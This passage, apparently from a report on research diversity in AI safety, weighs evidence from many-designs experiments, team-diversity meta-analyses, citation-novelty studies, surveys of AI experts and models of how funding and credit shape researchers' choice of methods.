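At the medians, the standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.4 times the sampling error across populations, 3.2 times across designs and 4 times across analysts. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the gap, because having more participants reduces sampling error and so raises H, even if the true effects are no more spread out. All the design estimates and 46 of the 70 population estimates are also available as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups as a fraction of a standard deviation. In that unit, the median spread of true effects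 was 0.23 across designs and 0.06 across populations, so designs varied about four times as much as populations, rather than the eight times suggested by the ratios above.

The evidence on designs and analysts is also thin. Ten of the eleven design estimates come from one project, by Landy and colleagues, which tested five hypotheses twice each. The highest estimate for analysts, 12.69, falls to 2.72 without two outliers. Critics of multi-analyst projects say that analysts sometimes disagree because the question was ambiguous, which would inflate the estimates. But analysts who share one dataset also share its sampling errors, so the statistical model understates how much they differ. Many of the experiments replicated across populations found no effect anywhere, which left little room for effects to vary between populations. Even so, the lowest estimates for designs and analysts are far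 above the median for populations, and only 4 of the 70 population estimates exceed 2.

### One question, forty-five experiments

The eleventh design estimate comes from *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), in which research teams designed experiments to test whether competition affects how morally people behave. Adam Smith and Karl Marx had taken opposite sides on this question. Each experiment had to run online, have one competitive condition and one control condition, pay participants real money and avoid deceiving them. The teams decided everything else. The organisers randomly picked 50 of the 95 teams that submitted a design, and 45 of those delivered working software.

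The teams measured morality in very different ways. Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, nine donations to charity, nine generosity towards other participants, and four something else. In January 2022 the organisers recruited 18,123 people through Prolific, an online platform, and assigned them at random to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each. They analysed all the results in the same way, so only design and chance could cause differences between them.

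On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations, but the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the average effect. Four designs gave strong evidence of harm and three gave weaker evidence, while one gave strong evidence of a benefit and another gave weaker evidence. Design accounted for about 73% of the variation in results (H = 1.92, the lowest of the eleven).

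Bad designs don't seem to explain the variation. Before the data came in, each team had rated ten of the other designs anonymously, and the ratings explained virtually none of it. A competent team whose design happened to show a benefit would have had no reason to suspect that most other designs pointed the other way. An AI safety team that tests a safeguard with a single benchmark could be in the same position.

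The experiment provides much less evidence about which researchers produce different designs. None of its preregistered hypotheses concerned the teams' disciplines or countries. Most of the researchers worked at European or American universities, many of them in economics, psychology or management, so a group without much geographic spread still produced conflicting answers. That fits the view that a field can get variety of method without geographic diversity. But teams from Lagos or Dhaka might have varied the designs even more, which the experiment wasn't set up to test.

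Because the organisers supplied the question, the experiment also couldn't reveal one that everybody had missed.

### Were the populations too alike?

In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) objected to the low figure for populations, arguing that any such estimate depends on which populations researchers sample. The replication projects had mostly used university students in Western countries, and experiments on similar people tend to give similar results. Using data from earlier work by two of them that had deliberately varied the samples, the three researchers calculated values of H between 1.7 and 9.6, which would put populations on a par with designs.

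Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, agreed that their samples were mostly Western and might understate the variation elsewhere, but they did not accept the new figures. The highest came from studies with only two samples each, too few for a meaningful estimate. The main study had eleven samples, ten recruited online and one of students in a laboratory. The critics had left out one of its five planned experiments, for which H was 1, and a planned analysis that excluded participants who failed an attention check.

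Across all five experiments, H ranged from 1.0 to 3.2. The reply gives a range of 1.0 to 1.6 after excluding inattentive participants, although its table lists 1.7 for an experiment on sunk costs (the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it).

Part of that drop occurs because leaving out inattentive people cut the sample from 6,438 to 4,037. A smaller sample has more sampling error, which lowers H even if the true effects stay the same. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, H fell from 3.0 to 1.6. If the excluded participants came evenly from all the samples, the smaller sample alone would have lowered H only to about 2.5, so attention seems to explain most of the difference.

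It is debatable whether inattention should count as a difference between populations, since some groups really are less attentive than others. But the main study gives a reason to attribute much of the variation to recruitment. Three of its samples came from Prolific, one restricted to Americans and one to Britons, and their results were very similar. Differences between recruitment platforms may have mattered more than differences between countries, perhaps because platforms screen and pay people differently.

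All the online participants in the disputed study were English speakers from three rich countries, so the median of 1.08 is probably too low for humanity as a whole. Results may still vary more between designs than between populations, but neither side has tested this across places as different as Sweden, Nigeria and rural India. That is the comparison that matters most to people who want research hubs outside the West.

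### From subjects to researchers

A more basic difficulty is that these are populations of research subjects, while the argument about hubs is about researchers. In AI safety, the counterpart of studying a new population would be running the same test on a different model or group of users. A researcher in San Francisco can test a safeguard with Hausa speakers without moving, but only if someone thinks to do it.

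Where researchers live or grew up would affect results mainly through the experiments they design and the analyses they choose. If researchers in Nairobi design different tests from those in Berkeley, that difference belongs in the table's second row, with a median of 3.36, not the first. The low figure for populations is therefore not evidence that a researcher's location is unimportant. Nor does the high figure for designs support recruiting economists, because two economists' experiments might differ as much as an economist's and a psychologist's.

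Extending the comparison from subjects to researchers would require knowing how strongly training and location predict the methods people choose. A project like the one on competition could measure this by recruiting teams from several disciplines in each of several countries and splitting the variation in their results between discipline and country. It would need many teams, because with only a few in each group, differences between individual teams would hide the effects of discipline and country.

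The replication projects do support the narrower conclusion that researchers in different laboratories usually get similar results when they follow a common protocol. This supports the earlier argument that a hub running the standard experiments would add little variety, though its results would be a useful check. The projects can't show what the hub's staff would do if they chose their own methods, because every laboratory had to follow the protocol.

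### Mixed teams and their performance

Studies of teams come closer to the practical choice, because they record the attributes of the people who do the work. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, collected 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, after searching in 13 languages. They sorted diversity into three categories:

| Category | Attributes | Average correlation with performance | Range expected to hold 80% of true correlations |
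|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Nationality, age, gender, ethnicity, sexuality | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | Academic degree, level of education, personality, values, intelligence | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | Function (a person's role, such as engineering or marketing), time in the job | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |

Nationality is therefore a demographic attribute, and academic degree is a cognitive one. A security engineer joining a team of programmers would add variety partly in academic degree and partly in function.

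A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in performance that goes along with diversity. Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to treat correlations below 0.1, or 1% of the variation, as too small to matter, and all three averages are far below that. Even job-related diversity accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation, and demographic diversity for about 0.02%.

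Nationality had little influence on the demographic average in the table, because gender and age supplied 73% of the demographic correlations and ethnicity another 9%. Degree supplied 28% of the cognitive correlations, and function 41% of the job-related ones. The table therefore doesn't show that profession matters three times as much as nationality. Taken separately, nationality, degree and function each had a small positive correlation with performance, distinguishable from zero but clearly below 0.1.

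How the categories rank also depends on how researchers measure performance. Many studies ask team members or their managers to rate it. When only objective measures were counted, such as sales or a sports team's results, demographic and job-related diversity each had a correlation of 0.025 with performance. This change could be due to chance, but it leaves little reason to rank one above the other.

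The averages are so small partly because diversity seems to help some teams and harm others. People with different backgrounds bring more knowledge to a problem, but they may also trust one another less and find it harder to communicate. Which effect is larger seems to depend partly on the work. In research and development teams the average correlation was 0.058, compared with 0.020 in other teams, and the difference came mainly from job-related diversity. Cognitive and job-related diversity were also associated with better results when tasks were complex, but demographic diversity was not. Because AI safety is complex research, these findings modestly support recruiting across professions, though a correlation of 0.058 accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation.

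Most of these studies were observational, so performance may have caused diversity. For example, a successful company may find it easier to attract staff from many countries. Top management teams, whose work has little in common with testing an AI model, made up 43% of the data. Studies with significant negative results for demographic diversity also appear less likely to have been published, so that average may be slightly too high.

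A team's ordinary performance is a poor guide to its blind spots. Suppose a philosopher on a safety team notices one serious hazard in ten years that everyone else would have missed, but otherwise the team works slightly more slowly because of long arguments about definitions. A one-year study of the team's output would probably show a small negative effect, even if that one discovery was worth many times the philosopher's salary.

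These studies also measure diversity within teams, while a hub creates a new team. An office in Nairobi staffed entirely by Kenyans has no diversity of nationality by this measure, although it might make the whole field more varied. The findings therefore apply mainly to established groups that hire foreigners or people from other professions. Wallrich and colleagues had hoped to test whether working remotely changes the effects of diversity, but too few studies reported whether their teams did so.

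### Collaboration across borders

Another approach is to look for variety in what researchers publish. Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018), in *International Research Collaboration*, expected papers by authors in several countries to be more original than others. To measure originality, they took each pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compared how often the pair occurs across all papers with how often it would occur by chance. A paper counts as highly novel if its more unusual pairs occur less often than they would by chance, and as highly conventional if its typical pair is more common than the typical pair in most papers.

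Their main analysis covered about 840,000 articles from 2005 and controlled for field, number of authors and number of references. To their surprise, each additional country represented on a paper lowered the odds that it was highly novel by about 5% and raised the odds that it was highly conventional by about 6.5%. Additional authors were associated with more novelty and less conventionality. The results for countries were similar in four earlier years of data and in a second database. Within six individual specialties, the association with the number of countries was either in the same direction or too weak to detect.

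Wagner and colleagues suggest that distance makes collaboration harder. Collaborators have to coordinate across time zones, often in a second language, and may keep a disagreement to themselves or defer to the lead author. They also miss the informal exchanges through which colleagues in one building pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. The data also fit other explanations. For example, researchers may look for foreign partners mainly when they already have a large, well-defined project.

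Familiarity may reduce these difficulties. *When Global Pipelines Generate Novelty* (Fassio, Mattsson and colleagues, 2026) examines 17,522 papers that scientists at the drug company AstraZeneca wrote with co-authors between 2000 and 2020. Joint papers by company scientists and academics in different countries tended to be more novel when they had once belonged to the same institution. Such ties made no apparent difference when both were in the same country. By analogy, a hub might work better with Berkeley researchers if some of its staff had worked there first, although those staff would also be the most likely to have assimilated.

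Both studies look at papers that people in different places write together, so neither shows that research from new places is conventional. People often hope that a hub's staff will instead pursue their own questions. The results are more relevant to how a hub should operate. If it mostly contributes to joint papers led from California, distance may make its work somewhat less original without giving it much independence.

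### Disciplines and countries in one dataset

Only one of these studies compares disciplines and countries on the same measure. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, applied the reference-list method to nearly 38 million journal articles. For each country, they divided its share of the world's novel papers by its share of all papers, so a ratio of 1 means the country produces novel papers at the average rate. Among 38 large producers between 1990 and 2019, the ratio ranged from 0.78 for Russia to 1.15 for Egypt. It was 1.01 for the United States, 1.04 for China and 0.96 for Britain. Ke and colleagues call these differences small.

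Disciplines differed much more. In the 2010s, 52% of chemistry papers were novel, compared with 41% in computer science, 33% in psychology and 21% in both economics and sociology.

Overall ratios can hide differences between countries, because each country has its own mix of disciplines. Comparing countries within one discipline removes that problem, and in computer science the differences are considerable. About 32% of Indian papers were novel, compared with 37% of Chinese, 46% of American and 51% of Swiss papers. If every discipline and every country gets equal weight, the standard deviation of the novelty rate is about 9 percentage points across the 16 disciplines compared, and about 4 points across the 38 countries within computer science. The variance across disciplines is therefore roughly five times the variance across countries within computer science.

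That ratio is close to the invented one of four to one, but it compares how often researchers cite unusual pairs of journals, not how often they make the same mistakes. Citation habits probably also explain much of the gap between disciplines. Chemistry borders on physics, biology, medicine and engineering, so chemists can easily combine journals that rarely appear together, while sociologists have fewer neighbouring fields to draw on. This problem affects comparisons of countries within a discipline less.

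Economics has one of the lowest novelty rates. Philosophy, which Ke and colleagues left out of the main comparison because it has few papers, is not much higher at 23%. Economists and philosophers could still be good recruits for AI safety. An economist who cites work on auctions beside work on language models would produce an unusual combination, even if the papers economists write for one another are conventional. The distance between the two literatures is what matters to the recruiting field, and the novelty rate within economics does not measure it.

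A country's position also changes from one discipline to another. The table gives the ratio for papers from the 2010s, where 1 is the world average for that discipline:

| Country | Medicine | Biology | Materials science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| China | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| India | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Britain | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
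| Japan | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The effect of location on originality depends on the discipline. India has the highest ratio of the five in biology and the lowest in computer science, while the numbers in Japan's row are all similar. One possible reason is that countries fund and reward the same discipline differently, but Ke and colleagues did not test this. They did check whether international collaboration was responsible, and found that most countries performed similarly with and without it.

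The figures for computer science need particular care because the dataset leaves out conference papers, which include much of the best AI research. Reference lists are also an indirect sign of blind spots. Researchers who combine distant fields may still overlook an obvious hazard, and those who repeat a famous experiment and find that its result was wrong may cite the same journals as everyone else.

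## What divides AI experts: discipline, employer or region

The argument about blind spots concerns what researchers believe, and reference lists only show what they have read. Several surveys have compared AI experts' stated views on timelines, risks and priorities by profession, employer or country. The gap between two groups' average answers is a rough first estimate of how much the members of each group have in common.

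### Economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 researchers at American policy organisations. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, which are mostly about geopolitics.

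Respondents gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave the slow scenario 38.6% on average and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave them 45.0% and 12.6%. Individuals within each group disagreed much more:

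| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress, middle half of answers | 17 to 60% | 17 to 60% | 30 to 66% | 20 to 60% |
| Median forecast of annual US growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Support for a federal job guarantee | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

Answers as spread out as those in the first row have a standard deviation of perhaps 25 to 30 percentage points. The gap of 6.4 points between the average economist and the average superforecaster would then account for only 1 or 2% of the variation in a group with equal numbers of each. With so few respondents, the gap could also be due to chance.

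The professions differed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The median AI expert expected annual growth of 5.3% by mid-century if progress is rapid, while the median economist expected 3.5%. Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, and compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers. Karger and colleagues conclude that the differences between the groups are still small compared with the disagreement within each one. They also found that economists disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they had different views of AI's economic effects, rather than of how fast AI will improve.

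AI experts and economists differed more on policy than on predictions. AI experts were two and a half times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee for all adults. Recruiting economists might therefore change a safety organisation's recommendations more than its predictions. But people can disagree about a job guarantee because they want different things, even if neither side is mistaken.

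A larger panel has produced a similar result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of a panel that initially included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports statistically small differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Superforecasters mostly agree with them but expect somewhat slower progress.

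The wording of the questions may have made the groups look more alike. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose each of the three scenarios in 2030, and the institute revised its report after critics objected that it had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. Karger and colleagues likewise asked which scenario a panel of experts would pick. An economist who thinks most experts are wrong has a reason to give the expected consensus instead of a personal view when answering such a question.

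### Safety specialists and other AI researchers

Differences of opinion are much larger between safety specialists and other AI experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics and a sixth from industry. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. For the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. For the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 respectively.

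Across all nine statements, safety researchers and academics differed by an average of 0.96 points, about four times the 0.23-point gap between academics and industry staff. However, the safety group had at most ten members, and its averages are all consistent with a group of only seven. Most of them had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may have shared teachers and a reading list as well as a speciality.

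Field also asked about eight technical terms, four of them from safety research. Many respondents had never heard of these concepts or knew only the name:

- **The alignment problem**: 33%.
- **Scalable oversight** (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors): 58%.
- **Instrumental convergence** (the tendency of systems with very different aims to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation): 63%.
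- **Coherent extrapolated volition** (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed): 77%.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

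Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That may be true of some sceptics, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. A small experiment in the survey could have helped to settle this. Respondents were randomly assigned to read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions barely changed whichever passage they read, though a short excerpt is a weak substitute for months of study.

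Whether someone knows these terms also partly depends on whether they have read the canon described earlier. Coherent extrapolated volition, for instance, comes from a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A researcher who has never heard of it may be unaware of a real danger, or may have approached the subject independently. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than other respondents about standard machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields, so each group might catch some of the other's mistakes.

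An older survey found a similar division between communities. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when there would be an even chance of AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely such AI was to have an extremely bad effect on humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe:

| Group | Replies | Median date for an even chance | Average probability of catastrophe |
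|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, many of them American, gave nearly the same answers. Both groups differed considerably from the conference attendees on catastrophe, but much less on dates. This suggests nationality mattered less than intellectual community. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a contrast between theoretical and technical groups, but they also report that the vast majority of those at the general-intelligence conferences did technical work. An interest in human-level AI may have set the attendees apart. The survey's two organisers had also helped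 to run the conferences, and attendees replied at much higher rates than the other groups.

### Divisions within safety and ethics research

Research on AI safety and ethics spans several disciplines. *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, surveyed 93 people who work in these areas: 32 in technical research, 26 in sociotechnical research (on how AI and society affect each other), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy. Respondents rated four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of human skills.

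The groups largely agreed on how serious the risks were. The only clear difference was that governance researchers considered them more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did. The normative group was too small for statistical comparison, so the survey provides almost no evidence on philosophers.

The disciplines disagreed more about what evidence to collect. Respondents rated methods that involve people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and methods that don't, such as building an automated benchmark. For a serious present-day risk, sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods an average of 0.74 points more useful than the others, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points more useful. Both groups valued human methods less when a risk was minor or distant. According to the statistical model, if a risk was both, sociotechnical researchers would have almost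 no preference and technical researchers would rate the other methods 0.29 points higher.

Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often, and more of them said they had held back from studying people because they were unsure how to do it or preferred existing data. A field made up mostly of technical researchers might therefore recognise the same risks as a mixed one but test for them in fewer ways. The survey cannot show whether a mixed field would think of more risks, because it gave respondents a list.

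The recruitment method probably narrowed the differences. Most invitations went to people who had attended a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. North America accounted for 47% of respondents and Europe for 44%, which leaves about eight people elsewhere, far too few for a comparison by region.

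AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together, and the links between the two communities depend on a few people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of these links. When the analysis left out the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. Hiring a few people who can work with both communities might therefore increase contact more than hiring many who stay in one.

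Individual careers look less divided. Among authors with at least two papers in the dataset, 51% had work classified under both safety and ethics. The classification relied on keywords, so a single ethics term in an otherwise technical body of work was enough to count, and the share with substantial experience of both is probably lower. Co-authorship is an indirect measure of intellectual difference, since two researchers may agree about a danger and never write together. The study did not compare authors' countries or training.

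### Where researchers studied, where they work and who employs them

Regional differences drew attention after a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, found that machine-learning researchers from Asia expected human-level AI much sooner than those from North America. A forecast from one region therefore might not represent the whole profession, though the survey did not show which region's forecast was more accurate.

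In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues used the same sampling method to survey 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports where respondents took their first degree, where they worked, and whether they were in academia or industry. Respondents often worked in a different region from the one where they took their first degree. While 39% had a first degree from Asia, only 12% worked there; 27% had a first degree from North America, and 54% worked there.

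Respondents rated how much they trusted companies, governments and other organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Zhang and colleagues estimated how these ratings varied with each attribute of the respondents, holding the others constant. Respondents with a first degree from the United States gave ratings 0.36 points lower than those with one from China. Working in the United States instead of China made almost no difference (0.005 points), and industry staff were only 0.07 points less trusting than academics.

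These results suggest that researchers keep some of the outlook of the country where they studied after they move. That supports the idea that migrants already add some geographic variety. But few respondents worked in China, so the estimate for place of work is imprecise. The true difference could be up to about a quarter of a point in either direction.

The regional gap was small on whether safety research should have higher priority. On a scale from −2 to 2, people with American degrees scored 0.09 points higher than people with Asian ones, and people working in the United States scored 0.07 points higher than people working in Asia. Academics and industry staff gave almost identical answers. The clearest difference was by gender, with men giving safety 0.48 points less priority than other respondents. Since 91% of the sample was male, gender might be another source of variety missing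 from the debate about disciplines and hubs.

Opinions on individual problems varied more. Respondents rated the importance of managing 13 issues on a scale from 0 to 3. Preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating civil liberties scored 2.81 among people with European degrees, 2.50 among those with American ones and 2.10 among those with Chinese ones. Chance alone would not easily explain the gap between the European and Chinese groups. The Chinese group rated making AI safe and aligned with human values higher than the other two did, averaging 2.53, compared with 2.23 for the European group and 2.19 for the American group.

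Chance could explain most of these differences. Across the 13 issues, the average gap between respondents with Chinese and American degrees was 0.18 points, while chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.14, given how few people rated each issue. The average gap between academia and industry was 0.09, about what chance would produce. The results are therefore consistent with a small effect of origin and no effect of employer. They don't rule out larger differences between particular companies, since the survey grouped all of industry together.

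No survey described here has enough respondents working in China, India or Africa to compare those places with the established centres. Evidence about people who left Asia is a poor substitute, because those who move abroad and publish at major conferences may differ from those who stay.

### From differences of opinion to shared errors

The surveys use different scales, but dividing each gap by the typical spread of individual answers makes them roughly comparable:

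| Groups compared | Question | Survey | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and other academics | Do people overstate catastrophic risks? | Field | 1.4 |
| Academics and industry staff | Do people overstate catastrophic risks? | Field | 0.25 |
| Economists and superforecasters | How likely is slow AI progress? | Karger and colleagues | 0.2 |
| First degree from China or the United States | Trust in organisations | Zhang and colleagues | 0.5 |
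| Workplace in China or the United States | Trust in organisations | Zhang and colleagues | 0.01 |
| Academics and industry staff | Trust in organisations | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 |
| First degree from Asia or the United States | Priority of safety research | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 |

The largest gap is between safety specialists and other AI researchers, though the two groups often have similar degrees. If this gap holds up in a larger sample, a safety team could gain a good deal of variety by recruiting machine-learning researchers from outside the safety community, even before hiring economists or opening an office abroad. The gap between workplaces is the smallest, but also one of the least certain.

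Small gaps between groups can still matter, because averaging people's estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. If 100 people shared a discipline that accounted for only 1% of the variance in their individual errors, it would contribute about as much to the error of their average as all their unshared errors combined.

The gaps are only rough guides to the variance components because the attributes overlap. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, about 60% of the economists were in Europe, while all the policy researchers worked for American organisations. The AI company staff differed from the economists in employer and probably in training. When AI experts forecast faster growth than economists, the reason could be discipline, employer, location or some combination. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists to match the continents and experience of everyone they had invited.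 This changed the growth forecasts slightly to moderately and some employment forecasts more, but it doesn't show the effect of either attribute because it adjusted for both at once.

Zhang and colleagues separated origin, workplace and employer more successfully, but nearly everyone in their sample belonged to one discipline. A survey that separated all four factors would need many respondents in each combination. Recruiting them would be hard, since Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and received 147 completed surveys. Experts who reply may also be unusually interested in the subject.

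Disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong. Safety researchers and other academics differ, on average, about whether people will always be able to turn off a dangerous AI, and they cannot both be right. If the other academics are mistaken, hiring more of them could make a safety team more varied but its average judgement worse.

Agreement does not show that a group is right. All the groups in the survey by Karger and colleagues forecast economic growth of about 2.5% to 2030. They had all received the same background information and historical data with the questions, which may have made their answers more similar. If the past is a bad guide to an economy with advanced AI, economists, AI experts and superforecasters may all have made the same mistake.

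The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue its monthly surveys through 2028 and track its panellists' accuracy. Once enough forecasts have come due, researchers could check whether economists tend to get the same questions wrong, and whether computer scientists get different ones wrong. This would be a better test because it would measure correlated error directly, at least for questions that can be settled within a few years.

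## How employers, funders and shared tools narrow the choice of methods

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers and found that academics and industry staff gave safety research almost the same priority. Their employers may still influence what they work on. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI will probably choose different projects if one needs a publication and the other has to help release a product. If most employers and funders reward the same kind of work, researchers could end up using the same methods wherever they live and whatever they studied.

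But rewards can also spread researchers out, as the earliest models of the problem showed.

### Credit for being first

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, nobody builds models, and they never find the structure in cases where only guesswork would have succeeded.

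Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about winning a prize. Everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it. A method therefore becomes less attractive as it gets crowded, and some chemists leave it.

Suppose that 30 researchers want to find out whether an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability. Inspecting the model's internals has at most a 50% chance of settling the question, and attacking the model to see what it reveals has at most a 25% chance. Each extra researcher closes a quarter of the gap between a method's current chance and its maximum:

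chance of success with n researchers = maximum × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up.

| Researchers on internals and on attacks | Chance that someone finds the answer | Each person's chance of the prize, internals | Each person's chance of the prize, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 | 50.0% | 1.7% | 6.3% for the first to switch |
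| 21 and 9 | 73.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 16 and 14 | 74.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

If all the researchers choose the better method, the group has a 50% chance of success. If each instead tries to maximize their own chance of winning the prize, the group's chance rises to 73.0%, close to the 74.1% that a well-informed planner could achieve. The first researcher to switch to attacks almost quadruples their chance of the prize, and others follow until nine have switched. A tenth would very slightly reduce their own chance by switching, so no one else does.

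Science has a similar reward system, the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

Rewards may fail to spread researchers across methods if a method achieves little until several people work on it. Kitcher uses a second formula for such methods. If each method in the example needs ten people to reach its full potential, a researcher who switches alone has only a 0.7% chance of the prize, compared with 1.7% for staying, so nobody moves. If three switch together, each has a 1.8% chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem by switching methods and taking their staff with them. A regional hub could do the same for a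 neglected method in AI safety if its funder were willing to pay for the hub.

People also need to know which methods are crowded. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project. Both had the same maximum chance of success and the same payoff, but the harder one needed more people. When scientists could see only the colleagues within half the maximum distance, most of them chose the easier project, and when they could see less than about 30% of that distance, nobody chose the harder one. Each saw only a few people on the easier project and concluded that it needed more. Distance represents how much scientists communicate, so a researcher in the next building whose employer keeps results secret counts as far away.

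The priority rule gives researchers little reason to check one another's results, because the second person to find something receives little or no credit. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the case for the rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule systematically discourages people from checking. A small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that alignment research has this problem. None of the ten papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%.

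### How a funder can shift a field without changing anyone's mind

Kitcher's prize goes to whoever finds the right answer, but many funders would prefer a particular answer. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how this preference can mislead a field of honest researchers.

Their example is the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged such drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, checked whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker approach. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views had not changed, but the money helped researchers like him publish a great deal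 and become influential. Suppressing irregular beats became the standard measure of success. A large trial later showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

To show that this could happen without anyone being corrupted, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers who choose between a drug and no treatment:

1. **Testing.** Each researcher tests whichever option they currently believe is better. On average, patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it.
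2. **Differences in method.** Researchers define success in different ways, so one may record a 50% success rate for the drug where another records 40%.
3. **Learning.** Everyone revises their beliefs according to the rules of probability, using their own results and those of their contacts.
4. **Funding.** The company supports anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is. Researchers normally run between 50 and 100 trials per round, and the company pays for 20 or 100 more.
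5. **Turnover.** In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.

The company's money has a lasting effect because newcomers replace researchers who leave, and they are more likely to learn their methods from researchers who run more trials. Suppose that five of the 20 researchers who might train a newcomer use methods that favour the drug, and that everyone runs 75 trials per round. The newcomer has a 25% chance of learning one of those methods. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 44%. The researchers it funds also produce more of the results that everyone else learns from.

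Even modest company funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the better option. This depended on variety, because the company could not have selected among researchers who all used the same method. Variety did some harm even without a company, because it allowed more researchers to use methods that made the worse option look better.

A public funder could make matters worse by rewarding productivity. Company money helped researchers qualify for public money too, so their methods spread further. The public funder improved the outcome only if it ignored company-funded trials when deciding whom to support.

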